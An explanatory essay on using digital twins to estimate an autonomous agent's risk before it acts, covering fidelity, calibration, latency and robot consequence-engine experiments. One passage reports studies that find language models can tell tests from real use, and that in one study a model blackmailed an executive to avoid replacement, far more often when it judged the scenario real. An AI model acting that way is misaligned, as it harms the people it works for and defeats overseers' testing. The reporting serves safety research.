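# Digital twins for estimating risk before an autonomous agent acts: fidelity, cost and overconfidence

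## What it means to simulate an action before taking it

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real system, updated with data from that system as it changes. The idea comes from manufacturing and aerospace, where engineers use twins to monitor machines and plan maintenance. An autonomous agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses its own actions, can try an action on the twin first and use the result to estimate the risk of taking that action for real.

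A hypothetical delivery robot has to carry a crate across a warehouse loading bay. A forklift is near the middle with its driver aboard, two people are unloading a lorry, and part of the floor is wet. The robot can take three routes (along the wall, straight across, or behind the forklift) and drive each one slowly, at normal speed or fast. That gives it nine options, and a tenth is to wait half a minute and then go straight across. The drive itself takes about ten seconds. Most of the ten options are probably harmless, but in one or two the robot may hit someone. Which ones are dangerous depends largely on what the forklift does next. The robot has a digital twin of the bay and itself, so it can simulate all ten options before it moves.

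### The loop

The procedure has five steps.

1. Copy the present state. Cameras and the robot's own sensors supply the position and speed of everything that moves, and the twin starts from those values.
2. Propose candidates. The robot's policy, the rule or model by which it chooses its actions, puts forward some actions that it has not yet carried out. These are the candidate actions.
3. Roll each one out. The twin applies a candidate to the copied state and computes what follows, up to a fixed horizon, which is how far ahead the run reaches in steps or seconds. One such run is a rollout.
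4. Score the outcomes for harm. A collision with a person counts heavily, a dropped crate less so.
5. Act, revise or refuse. A gate, the component that blocks or admits a candidate according to its risk, compares the scores with some limit. If no candidate passes, the robot can propose new ones, or take its fallback action, such as staying put or calling a person.

*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes nearly this loop for a mobile robot, and two details of the design also apply to the loading bay. The simulator must return to exactly the same starting state before each candidate action, or the comparison means little. It must also contain a copy of the robot's own controller, because the real robot will brake or swerve if something comes at it during a ten-second crossing, and a rollout without the controller would simulate a robot that keeps driving without reacting.

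Winfield also separates safety from usefulness. In his example, a robot has a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. Two of its four possible moves, turning right and standing still, pass the safety check and go to the controller. The controller selects the right turn because standing still would not bring the robot closer to its destination.

### The live link

A digital twin differs from other simulations in how data pass between the real object and its copy. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorted the manufacturing literature by how much of this exchange is automatic, and *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme. In a digital model, no data flow automatically in either direction. If someone measured the loading bay in March and typed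 in the results, the model will show bare floor where a pallet has stood since April. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the real object to the copy but not back. Camera feeds keep the simulated bay current, but a supervisor who sees trouble on the screen has to radio the robot. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so a bad result in simulation can stop the robot from acting without anyone relaying it.

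The boundary between a shadow and a twin is less firm than this suggests. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) also centres its definition on two-way interaction, but allows the return path to run through a person. The supervisor with the radio is therefore part of a twin under that definition, though she is working from a shadow under the stricter scheme. Many people use "digital twin" for systems that meet neither definition, so a paper with the term in its title may describe a system that has never changed what a machine did. In *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026), San, Rasheed and colleagues say that some so-called twins are dashboards or isolated simulations. Kritzinger and Karner found little work on full twins in 2018, and Chen and colleagues cite a later review in which fewer than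 10% of the studies demonstrated any feedback from the virtual side to the physical one.

Live data keep the twin's state current but do not by themselves correct its rules of motion. The simulated forklift may be in exactly the same position as the real one and still stop in half the distance, because the simulator's builder assumed dry concrete and the real floor is wet. Some twins use incoming data to re-estimate quantities such as friction, but this helps only if the builder included the right quantity in the model.

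### Twins, world models and sandboxes

A world model is the predicting part. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Developers often train one on recorded experience instead of writing down the physics. On its own, a world model of loading bays has no connection with the bay in front of the robot this afternoon. Once live data from that bay keep it in step, it becomes part of a twin. (Predictive guardrails for software agents, which forecast the effect of a command before it runs, also rest on world models.)

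A sandbox executes an action instead of forecasting it, running the command in an isolated copy of a software environment without touching the live system. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes a program that uses both methods to repair computer networks after an attack. A lightweight simulation, which reduces each server to a few true-or-false facts, computes how the attack might spread and helps decide which server to repair first. The proposed repair commands then run on a working replica of the network before anyone deploys them.

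Gao and colleagues call the whole arrangement a digital twin. *RAI Digital Twin*, a design pattern for responsible AI from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, uses the term only for simulation and treats a sandbox with its own hardware and software as a separate tool. CSIRO's distinction seems more useful here because the two methods fail in different ways. A simulation can be wrong about anything its builders simplified, while a sandbox shows how the software inside it really behaves but can't show the behaviour of anything the copy leaves out, such as an outside payment service. The loading-bay robot has to rely on simulated physics because there is no duplicate bay, with people in it, where it could test its actions.

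### Where the agent stands

Chen and colleagues find two conventions for what counts as the digital twin when an agent is involved. The first applies the term only to the synchronised simulation, which a separate agent consults. The second applies it to the agent and simulation together as a single system. *Digital Twin AI* (2026), a survey, follows the second convention and treats the agents that plan and act as part of the digital twin system.

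*Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) describes a twin that screens actions without running any rollouts. Several robot arms, each controlled by a language-model agent, send the twin their intended actions and the constraints on them. The twin uses rules to check which actions exclude, accompany or depend on one another. It then admits a set of actions that do not conflict and sends every other arm a short instruction to yield or to wait.

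A gate of this kind does not fit neatly into the usual rankings of digital twins, because it can stop an action but never starts one. San and colleagues grade twins from 0 to 5. At level 4, a twin ranks options for people but does not act, and at level 5 it acts.

Both conventions describe the same loop, as Chen and colleagues point out, but the choice between them bears on how independent the check is. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a dissertation, defines an agent as a software component that interprets its context and reasons towards an objective, where "context" means the digital representation of the system and its surroundings. Such an agent takes its whole picture of the world from a digital copy. If the cameras miss a person behind the lorry, that person is missing both from the state in which the agent picks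 its route and from the rollouts that ought to expose a bad choice. The loading-bay robot is separate from its twin, which makes it clearer what depends on what, but the two share cameras and therefore have the same blind spots.

### The risk estimate

Step four of the loop needs a number. The pre-action risk estimate is the estimated probability of harm if the agent takes the candidate action now:

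r(s, a) = P(harm within the horizon | present state s, candidate action a)

The risk estimate uses standard concepts from planning theory. Gao and colleagues describe their network by P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. Chaining these steps, with the policy supplying every action after the first, gives the probability of each possible course of events up to the horizon. The risk r is the total probability of the courses that contain a harm. A twin usually estimates r by sampling courses instead of adding up all their probabilities. If 3 of 200 rollouts of a crossing end in a collision, the estimate is 1.5%.

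The agent seldom knows the state s exactly. The defenders in Gao and colleagues' setting see only alerts and logs, so the planner works with a belief, which is a probability for each state the network might be in. The defenders also generally do not know the attacker's tactics, which affect what happens next. In the loading bay, suppose the sensor readings support a 90% chance that the forklift driver will stay where he is and a 10% chance that he is about to reverse. Driving straight across carries a risk of 0.1% if he stays and 20% if he reverses. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case, in which he reverses. A twin that simulated only the most likely state would estimate the risk at 0.1%.

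When harms vary widely in severity, the agent can instead use expected severity, which weights the severity of each outcome by its probability. Winfield moves partway toward this by replacing a yes-or-no collision flag with a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), on which a low-speed collision might score 4. He does this with good reason, since the robot can then choose the least bad action even when every candidate would fail a yes-or-no test. But the scale combines likelihood and severity (a move "likely to fall into a hole" scores 10), and while a stated risk of 2% can be checked over enough crossings, it is hard to see what record of outcomes could show that a score of 4 was wrong.

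### Testing, training and acting

Developers also use simulation to test and train agents before release. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes a twin that generates dangerous traffic scenarios, evaluates driving software on them, and uses a map of risk over space and time to guide the software's training.

That work concerns a driver's conduct over many situations, whereas the check before an action concerns one crossing from one state and must finish before the forklift moves. A robot might have only one accident in 100,000 test crossings and still end up in a bay where its preferred route carries a 5% risk. Chen and colleagues distinguish offline functions, which run outside the system's operation, from online functions, which use its current data to support decisions. They say the speed an online function needs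 depends on the system being controlled. The CSIRO pattern covers both uses. In online use, the twin sends a warning before the AI system's decision takes effect.

### Origins

John Holland, the computer scientist who invented the genetic algorithm, argued in a 1992 essay that adaptive systems differ from merely complicated ones because their parts have internal models and act on what those models predict. Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems*, which summarizes the essay, gives his example of oil prices rising because people anticipate a shortage, whether or not it happens. Winfield quotes Holland as saying that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of actions "without actually committing itself to those actions", and derives from this the consequence engine, a simulator inside a robot that estimates what each action would cause.

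The digital twin developed separately. The National Academies trace the concept to Michael Grieves's work on product life cycle management in the early 2000s, and the name to a NASA planning exercise around 2010 that John Vickers co-led. Much of the early work modeled airframes and aircraft engines to help engineers decide when a part needed attention, a decision that can wait until the aircraft has landed. Holland wrote about looking ahead in general, which didn't require keeping a model matched to a particular machine. An agent that simulates before acting needs a model that is both faithful to the real system and quick to run, and much of the difficulty comes from combining the two.

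### Three questions

Fidelity is how closely the simulation matches the real system in the quantities that matter to the decision, such as the forklift's stopping distance but not the colour of the crates. Running more rollouts makes the risk estimate more stable, but it does not reduce model discrepancy, the difference between the simulation and reality. The National Academies advise builders to choose a level of fidelity that suits the twin's purpose and fits the available computing power and budget. They also report that organisations eager to use twins do not always understand how well those twins match reality.

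A simulation may be too slow to use before the agent has to act. Winfield cites a simulation of a humanoid robot that ran at a quarter of real time on workstation hardware from about 2012. At that speed, simulating a ten-second crossing once takes 40 seconds, and simulating each of the ten candidates once takes more than six minutes. Computers have improved since, but a usable risk figure may need hundreds of rollouts per candidate. A common remedy is a surrogate model, a fast approximation trained to imitate the slower simulator. It is usually less accurate, so a builder has to consider speed and accuracy together.

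How far the agent should trust a risk estimate depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 1% of the actions given a 1% risk cause harm. Winfield argues that errors here cannot do much damage, because the safety check only removes actions from the controller's list. If it wrongly passes an unsafe action, the robot does no worse than it would have without the check, and if it wrongly blocks a safe one, the robot is only more cautious than necessary.

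This argument seems hasty, because two errors that are each tolerable on Winfield's account can together cause a collision that the unchecked robot would have avoided. Suppose that without the twin, the robot would have gone slowly along the wall, which is safe. The twin wrongly blocks that crossing and wrongly passes the fast one behind the forklift, so the robot takes the fast one and collides. The argument also depends on the agent behaving as it did before it had the check. If the designers let the robot drive faster because it has the check, or if the robot takes whichever of the ten crossings looks best in simulation, a wrong estimate can make it more dangerous than it would be with no estimate.

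## Deciding what the twin must reproduce

No twin can copy a loading bay in full, so its builder has to choose what to leave out. Early definitions of digital twins gave little help with that choice. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, trace the first definition to a 2010 roadmap in which NASA called for an "ultra-realistic" simulation. A later definition by Grieves ranged from the atomic level to the overall geometry. The National Academies' advice to make a twin "fit for purpose" is more useful, and it covers the type of model, its resolution and parameters, and the quantities it predicts.

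Suppose the builder has two twins of the bay to choose from. One looks like a photograph, down to the scuffs on the lorry, but its floor is dry. In the other the forklift is a plain box and the people are cylinders, but the floor is as slippery as the real one. The forklift is moving at 3 m/s when the driver sees the robot 1.2 m in front of him and brakes at once. If the grip of the tyres limits his braking, the stopping distance is

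d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. With a dry-floor value of 0.6, the forklift stops in 0.76 m and misses the robot by 44 cm. With a wet-floor value of 0.3, it needs 1.53 m and hits the robot. The real floor is wet, so the handsome twin approves a crossing that ends in a collision and the crude one rejects it.

The ranking could reverse for a different decision. If the question were whether the robot's cameras would detect a worker in a dark jacket, the twin would have to produce realistic images, and cylinders would be useless.

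A builder can find out which quantities matter by varying each one over its plausible range and watching the result. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, recommends a statistical version, called sensitivity analysis, for deciding which uncertainties deserve more work. For a gate, the useful result is how many of the ten candidates switch between passing and failing. Changing the colour of the crates switches none of them, while lowering the friction from 0.6 to 0.3 may switch several. The method is limited because a builder can only vary what is already in the model.

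It is harder to judge whether the whole twin is good enough, which the National Academies regard as an open mathematical problem. Methods for assessing fidelity are mature for some models of a single physical discipline, but less so for models learned from data and for several models coupled together. A twin of a loading bay couples models of tyres, people and software. Chen and colleagues add that developers usually build and evaluate these components separately, although errors spread between them once they are connected. Surrogate models, for instance, are usually judged on average accuracy rather than on whether they lead to better decisions. A surrogate could be accurate to 2 cm on average and still make its worst errors when a person and a forklift are close together, which is when the gate's decision depends most on accuracy.

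A rollout combines the present state, the dynamics (the rules by which the state changes), the behaviour of other actors and the agent's own behaviour. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other three are right.

### The present state

Copying the present state takes time. A camera takes a picture, software finds the forklift in it, and a network carries the position to the twin. If this takes 0.5 s, a forklift moving at 3 m/s is already 1.5 m from where the twin places it, which is about the distance it needs to stop on the wet floor. If the rollouts take another 2 s, the forklift travels 6 m more before the robot has an answer.

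Keeping the twin in step with the real system is called synchronisation, and Zech and David give it its own layer in a twin's architecture. One remedy they describe for delay is edge computing, which means processing data close to the machine instead of sending it to a distant server. This shortens the lag but cannot remove it, so each reading also needs a time stamp. The twin can then calculate the age of the camera's picture and move the forklift forward to where it should be now. If the driver has held his speed, this removes the whole 1.5 m error. If he started braking on the wet floor just after the camera took the picture, the twin places him about 0.37 m too far along, which is still a much smaller error.

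Without time stamps, the twin mixes readings of different ages. If the robot's position is 0.05 s old and the forklift's is 0.5 s old, the rollouts start from an arrangement that never existed.

Sensor error adds to the problem, and it affects speed more than position. Suppose the camera can misplace the forklift by up to 5 cm in either direction. The twin calculates speed from two positions taken 0.1 s apart, so the distance between them can be wrong by 10 cm and the speed by 1 m/s. This matters little in the first half second of a rollout, but by the tenth second it can put the forklift's predicted position off by about 10 m.

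Data assimilation reduces such errors by combining the twin's forecast with the new reading and giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the twin forecasts that the forklift is 4.0 m from the wall, with a standard error of 0.3 m, and the camera measures 4.6 m, with a standard error of 0.1 m. Each value is usually weighted by one over the square of its standard error, so the camera reading gets nine times the weight of the forecast and the combined estimate is 4.54 m. This works when the errors are random and independent. If someone knocked the camera last week and it places everything 40 cm too far to the left, the twin's estimates will shift left too, but their calculated standard errors will still be small. The National Academies therefore ask for continuous assessment of the models as well as assimilation of the data.

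Staleness also affects things that hardly move. Zech and David describe a test building with moisture sensors in its walls. The loading bay has no such sensors in its floor. Its cameras update the forklift's position in the twin many times a second, but the twin keeps the wet patch where a worker marked it this morning, even if the water has since spread to the route along the wall.

### The dynamics

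The dynamics include numbers that no sensor measures directly, such as friction or brake strength. The builder estimates them by running the simulator with different values and keeping those that best reproduce recorded behaviour. Statisticians call this calibration too, but the term here is parameter fitting, to avoid confusion with the calibration of probabilities.

Parameter fitting can go wrong even with perfect measurements. Suppose the robot's brakes take 0.2 s to engage and the simulator has no such delay. The floor is dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and the builder records emergency stops from 2 m/s. The robot travels 0.40 m before the brakes engage and 0.34 m after, for a total of 0.74 m. Without the delay, the simulator can match that distance only if the friction coefficient is lowered to about 0.28. The twin now reproduces every recorded stop exactly, but someone reading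 its parameters would conclude that the floor was wet. When the robot passes a worker at 0.5 m/s, the twin predicts that it can stop in under 5 cm, when it actually needs 12 cm.

The difference that remains between simulation and reality when every parameter has its true value is the model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, made it an explicit part of the fitting. Before them, the usual practice was to adjust the parameters until the simulator matched the data and then to predict with the adjusted values, as the builder did with the brakes. Their method carries the remaining uncertainty about the parameters into the predictions and tries to correct for whatever mismatch is left at the best fit. They illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk and with a simulated nuclear accident. In O'Hagan's later notation, each observation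 z at conditions x is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulator, θ its parameters, δ the discrepancy and ε the measurement error. Ordinary fitting leaves out δ. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that the fitting procedure then adjusts the parameters to compensate for errors in the model's structure.

O'Hagan uses a machine that converts effort into work to show how badly this can turn out. The simulator is a straight line, work = β × effort, and the true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses a little to friction, so its output falls further below the line as effort rises. Fitting the line to 11 observations at efforts between 2 and 6 gave a β of 0.533, with a stated uncertainty of 0.023. Fitting it to 91 observations gave 0.528, with an uncertainty of 0.007. The extra data barely changed the estimate but made it look far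 more certain, and the estimate was now off by more than 17 times its stated uncertainty. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) describe the general result as biased and over-confident estimates and predictions.

Kennedy and O'Hagan represent δ by a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown smooth curve. In the machine example, including δ this way gives good predictions within the range of the data, and they improve as data accumulate. Outside that range more data do not help, because they contain no information about the discrepancy there. The observations alone also cannot identify the true β, because for any value of β, some curve δ makes the sum fit perfectly. O'Hagan got much closer to the truth by building in what an engineer would know about friction, namely that the losses are zero at zero effort and increase with effort.

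In the robot's case, this is a reason to look for the missing physics before adding a statistical correction. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* suggests collecting data under several operating conditions. Brake tests at two speeds would have been enough to expose the delay, because no single friction value fits stopping distances of both 12 cm from 0.5 m/s and 74 cm from 2 m/s.

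A harder problem is that the robot has to predict something its builder has hardly ever observed. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that a discrepancy term fitted to one quantity does not reveal how the model's errors affect another. A builder can compare thousands of simulated and real forklift positions, but the gate depends on the probability of a collision, and the bay may never have had one. The National Academies advise relying mainly on data when decisions stay within recorded conditions, as with an aircraft engine in a large monitored fleet, and mainly on a mathematical model when they go beyond them, as with the climate. The bay needs some of both, because its records contain plenty of ordinary crossings, but the rollouts that decide whether a crossing is safe are mostly those in which something unusual happens.

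### Other people

The forklift driver and the two people unloading the lorry will also act during the ten seconds. The simplest model has each of them continue at the same speed and direction, which is reasonable for about a second. Replaying recorded movements gives more realistic paths, but the people in the recording cannot react to a robot that was not there. A simulated worker would walk straight into the robot where a real one would step aside, so the twin would overestimate the risk. A model in which people react to the robot avoids this problem, but its builder has to model those reactions accurately.

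Language models are an appealing way to simulate people's reactions because they are trained on a great deal of writing about what people do. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they stand in for particular individuals. The researchers used a panel of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They put each person's answers into a language model's prompt and asked it to respond as that person would. These twins receive no further data after the questionnaire, so under the strict scheme from manufacturing they are digital models. Between April and June 2025, the researchers ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of the panel members, gave the twins the same questions and compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They registered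 the studies and outcomes in advance.

The study measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1 out of a range of 6, so the accuracy is 0.833. The study also measured correlation across people, which is high when the twins put people in the right order, even if every answer is somewhat off.

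| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore gave no significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, but only to a weak 0.2. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, and Peng and colleagues got little improvement from other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation from any setup was 0.232. The weak correlations may be partly due to the questionnaire. A conventional statistical model given the same personal information, and trained on the real answers of up to 650 participants, also stayed below a correlation of 0.29, so people's answers to new questions may be hard to predict.

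An earlier study built twins from two-hour interviews and reported that they predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. Peng and colleagues note that the study's data are not public and that its high correlation compares one person's answers across questions rather than comparing people with each other.

The paper describes five distortions in the twins' answers. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins resemble each other too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were on average closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The second is stereotyping, as the twins' answers were closer still to those of a model given only the person's demographics. The third is representation bias, with higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes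 and moderate political views. The fourth is ideological bias, as the twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts were. The fifth is hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, and in new experiments they did not show some well-known quirks of human choice. They did reproduce one such quirk in a classic experiment, probably because the model's training data described it.

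All of this comes from questionnaires, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether a language model can predict where someone will walk. The distortions are still a concern for a builder. Too little variation is perhaps the worst, because accidents tend to involve unusual people. Suppose people take 1 s on average to notice the robot, with a standard deviation of 0.3 s, and anyone who takes more than 1.6 s is in danger. If the times are normally distributed, about 2.3% of people are in danger. A twin with the correct average but half the standard deviation would estimate about 0.003%. Hyper-rationality would also make the twin underestimate the danger if it carried over from questionnaires to physical behaviour, since the simulated driver would always check his mirror before reversing.

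A twin's estimates may correlate with the true values without being accurate. It may correctly rank two drivers by carelessness without accurately estimating how careless either one is, and the gate depends on that estimate.

### The agent itself

A candidate action is the first step of a rollout. If the robot decides once a second, a ten-second crossing contains the candidate and nine later decisions, which the twin must predict with its copy of the robot's policy.

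Besides running an exact copy of the policy's code, the twin must give that copy the kind of input that the real policy receives. The simulator has the forklift's current position without delay or error. If it passes this straight to the copy, the copy reacts half a second earlier than the real robot, which at 3 m/s gives it 1.5 m of extra room in every emergency. The builder can prevent this by adding the real input's lag and noise to the simulated input. The copy must also be updated whenever the developers change the real policy, or the twin will keep predicting the old policy's behaviour.

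If the robot consults the twin before each decision, an accurate copy of the robot would have to do the same. The simulated robot would then need its own twin, containing another copy of the robot, and so on without end. The number of rollouts grows quickly even over a few levels. With ten candidate actions and one rollout for each, the first level needs 10 rollouts. Each of those contains nine later decisions, and each decision needs ten more rollouts, so the second level needs 900. The third needs 81,000.

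The regress ends if every simulated twin looks ahead only to the end of the original ten seconds, because nothing is left to simulate at the last decision. But the robot would in effect be planning the whole crossing, and ten options at each of ten decisions make ten billion possible sequences.

Builders usually stop the regress in one of two ways. They can give the copy a fixed, simpler policy that consults no twin, such as "follow the route and brake if anything comes within two metres". Or they can set a depth limit, so that the copy consults a twin, but the copy inside that twin uses the simple policy. Both make the simulated robot different from the real one. If consulting the twin makes the real robot safer, the simpler copy will have more accidents than the real robot, and the risk estimate will be too high. If the twin has a flaw that leads the real robot into danger, the simpler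 copy will not make that mistake, and the estimate will be too low.

A third option is to change the robot to match the copy. The loading-bay robot could consult its twin once, before setting off, and then follow the simple policy until it reaches the other side. The copy would then be exact and there would be no regress. However, the robot could not use the twin again halfway across, when it would have better information about the forklift. This limitation seems acceptable for a ten-second crossing, but it would not be for a task that takes an hour.

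### Agents that recognise a simulation

When the agent is a language model, an identical copy can still behave differently from the original because it may notice signs that its surroundings are simulated. For example, a simulated mailbox might contain no spam, or every colleague might have a name like "John Smith".

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for simulating an agent, because the agent may detect the simulation.

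A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, gives some evidence of this. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about the runs may account for part of the difference. But if a similar gap exists between an agent in the world and its copy in a twin, the copy will behave better in the rollouts than the agent will in the world. Running more rollouts will not correct this, since the copy has the same clues every time.

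A builder can reduce the problem by making the simulated inputs from recorded real ones, with their clutter and typing errors left in. The builder can also check the copy inexpensively by giving it a situation the real agent has already faced, in the form the twin would present it, and seeing whether the copy chooses the same actions about as often.

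## Simulating before acting in robots, vehicles and power grids

In the first half of 2014, Christian Blum, a doctoral student from Berlin, worked with Winfield's group in Bristol to build the consequence engine Winfield had proposed, a simulator inside a robot. Winfield recounts this in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014). The tests that followed are old, but they are still useful to someone building a similar check because the researchers ran one of them both on real robots and entirely in simulation. Comparing the two results gives some idea of how much model discrepancy worsens the results.

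### The consequence engine

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, describe the design. The engine has five main parts.

- A tracker supplies the position and heading of every robot. The researchers used a motion-capture system, in which cameras follow reflective markers on the robots.
- A world model contains the arena and its walls. The researchers programmed it in advance, so the engine could not allow for a wall that someone had moved.
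- A robot model describes the bodies, sensors and motors of the equipped robot and the robots around it.
- A copy of the controller runs exactly the same code as the real one.
- An evaluator examines the simulated paths and labels each candidate action safe or dangerous.

The engine runs alongside the robot's controller and blocks dangerous actions, leaving the controller to choose from the rest. Winfield and Blackmore (2022), in *Experiments in artificial culture*, report that the engine typically simulates 30 candidate actions for 10 s each and starts again every 0.5 s. The simulator therefore has to cover 300 s in half a second, which is 600 times faster than real time. The group achieved this with Stage, an existing two-dimensional simulator, on a laptop connected to the robot by wifi.

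The engine runs only one rollout per candidate, so it produces a yes or a no rather than a probability of harm. In the loading bay, a single rollout could show the forklift driver staying put or reversing, but not how likely each is.

The engine also simplifies the robot's future behavior. The simulated robot follows one candidate instruction, such as "drive to this point and avoid obstacles on the way", for the whole rollout, while the real robot can switch to a different candidate every half second. This simplification is one way to avoid a regress in which each twin needs another twin inside it.

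Thirty rollouts use up the whole half second, so Blum and colleagues added two shortcuts. The engine ignores robots and destinations outside an area around the robot that extends further ahead than behind. It also varies each candidate's horizon between 7.5 and 15 s. If a rollout contains no danger, the next one for that candidate is 50% longer. Otherwise, the engine shortens the horizon by 20% and reruns the rollout immediately.

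The horizon was limited partly to save computing time and partly because, over a long enough period, almost every action brings the robot near another robot. A robot that rejected all such actions would never move. But shortening the horizon can hide a real conflict. If the engine predicts a conflict 9 s ahead and then cuts the horizon from 10 s to 8 s, the conflict drops out of the rollout although nothing in the arena has changed. This seems harmless for a slow robot that will simulate again in half a second, but it would matter more for a heavy vehicle that cannot stop quickly.

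### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues tested the engine in an arena 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. One robot had to drive from one end to the other while five others, representing pedestrians looking at their phones, moved around. Those five had no engine, only infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres and a simple reflex to turn away from obstacles.

The equipped robot had 18 possible destinations in a six-by-three grid, and the limited area of attention reduced these to about nine rollouts per cycle. An action counted as dangerous if any other robot came within 22 cm during the rollout. Each candidate had a value for its progress towards the far end, and the engine subtracted a large penalty from this value if the action was dangerous. The controller then took the candidate with the highest value.

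When every candidate is dangerous, this rule subtracts the same amount from each, so the robot takes the one that makes the most progress, however close it passes to another robot. Winfield's danger scale from 0 to 10 could separate a near miss from a collision, but the corridor experiment used a yes-or-no label. The robot in the loading bay would also need a fallback action for this case.

For comparison, the same robot made the crossing without the engine. It drove straight for the far end and turned aside only when its infrared sensors detected something. The researchers ran each version 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation, with the same starting positions for both versions.

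| Average per crossing | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

On real robots, the engine reduced the time spent too close to another robot from roughly 5 s per crossing to under 1 s, but the crossing took 12 s longer. Winfield (2018) wrote in a later review, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, that the likelihood of another robot coming too close falls to zero, but the measured figures are low, not zero.

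With the engine, the share of time that was unsafe was about six times higher on real robots than in simulation. Blum and colleagues attribute this to the reality gap, their term for model discrepancy. The simulated version had no such gap because the same simulator moved the robots and predicted their movements. A builder who tests a gate only in the simulator the gate uses should therefore expect the result to overstate the gate's safety.

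The simulated figures may also overstate the engine's performance because the researchers excluded 10–20% of the purely simulated runs from the analysis. In those runs, a robot got stuck on a wall or, rarely, on another robot, which did not happen with real robots. The researchers suspected that the simulated infrared sensor responded too weakly, but they could not correct it without making the simulated paths worse.

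To measure the engine's prediction errors, the researchers let six robots drive for 489 s and compared their paths with the predictions. The error grew steadily with the prediction horizon. The motion-capture system's coordinates were about 3° out of line with the arena, and this was probably the main cause, rather than the simulator's physics. A better model of the wheels and motors would not have corrected the misalignment, which shifts a predicted position sideways by about 5 cm over 1 m of travel, or nearly a quarter of the safety distance.

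Without the engine, the simulated robots also took almost 6 s longer than the real ones to cover the same 1.93 m. If the engine's own rollouts were equally slow, after 10 s they would place the robot about 22 cm short of its real position, an error equal to the entire safety distance. The engine can tolerate such errors because it restarts from the tracker's data every half second. Its predictions improve as two robots approach each other, because it has to predict fewer seconds ahead.

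The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because the robot without the engine never tried to keep 22 cm away from the others. Its reflexes still prevented collisions, so the experiment shows that simulation helped a robot keep its distance, but not that it prevented collisions. It also leaves open how well a robot would do with the same tracking data and a plain rule, such as steering away from anything within 30 cm. The tracking data were much better than most robots would have. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that working out the positions of other robots from a camera is difficult and would take processor time from the simulation.

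Only one robot in the corridor had an engine, but Winfield also describes a test in which two robots with engines approached each other head-on. Each simulated the other as holding its course. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned towards each other at the same moment because each had predicted that the other would go straight, and they needed a few more turns to get past. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the cause is built into the design, so a warehouse that put the same engine in every robot should expect it.

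### The robot and the hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used the engine to protect someone other than the robot running it. They marked out a virtual hole, 60 cm square, in an arena measuring 2.2 m by 1.8 m. The robot with the engine had the hole in its world model. A second robot, standing in for a person, had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

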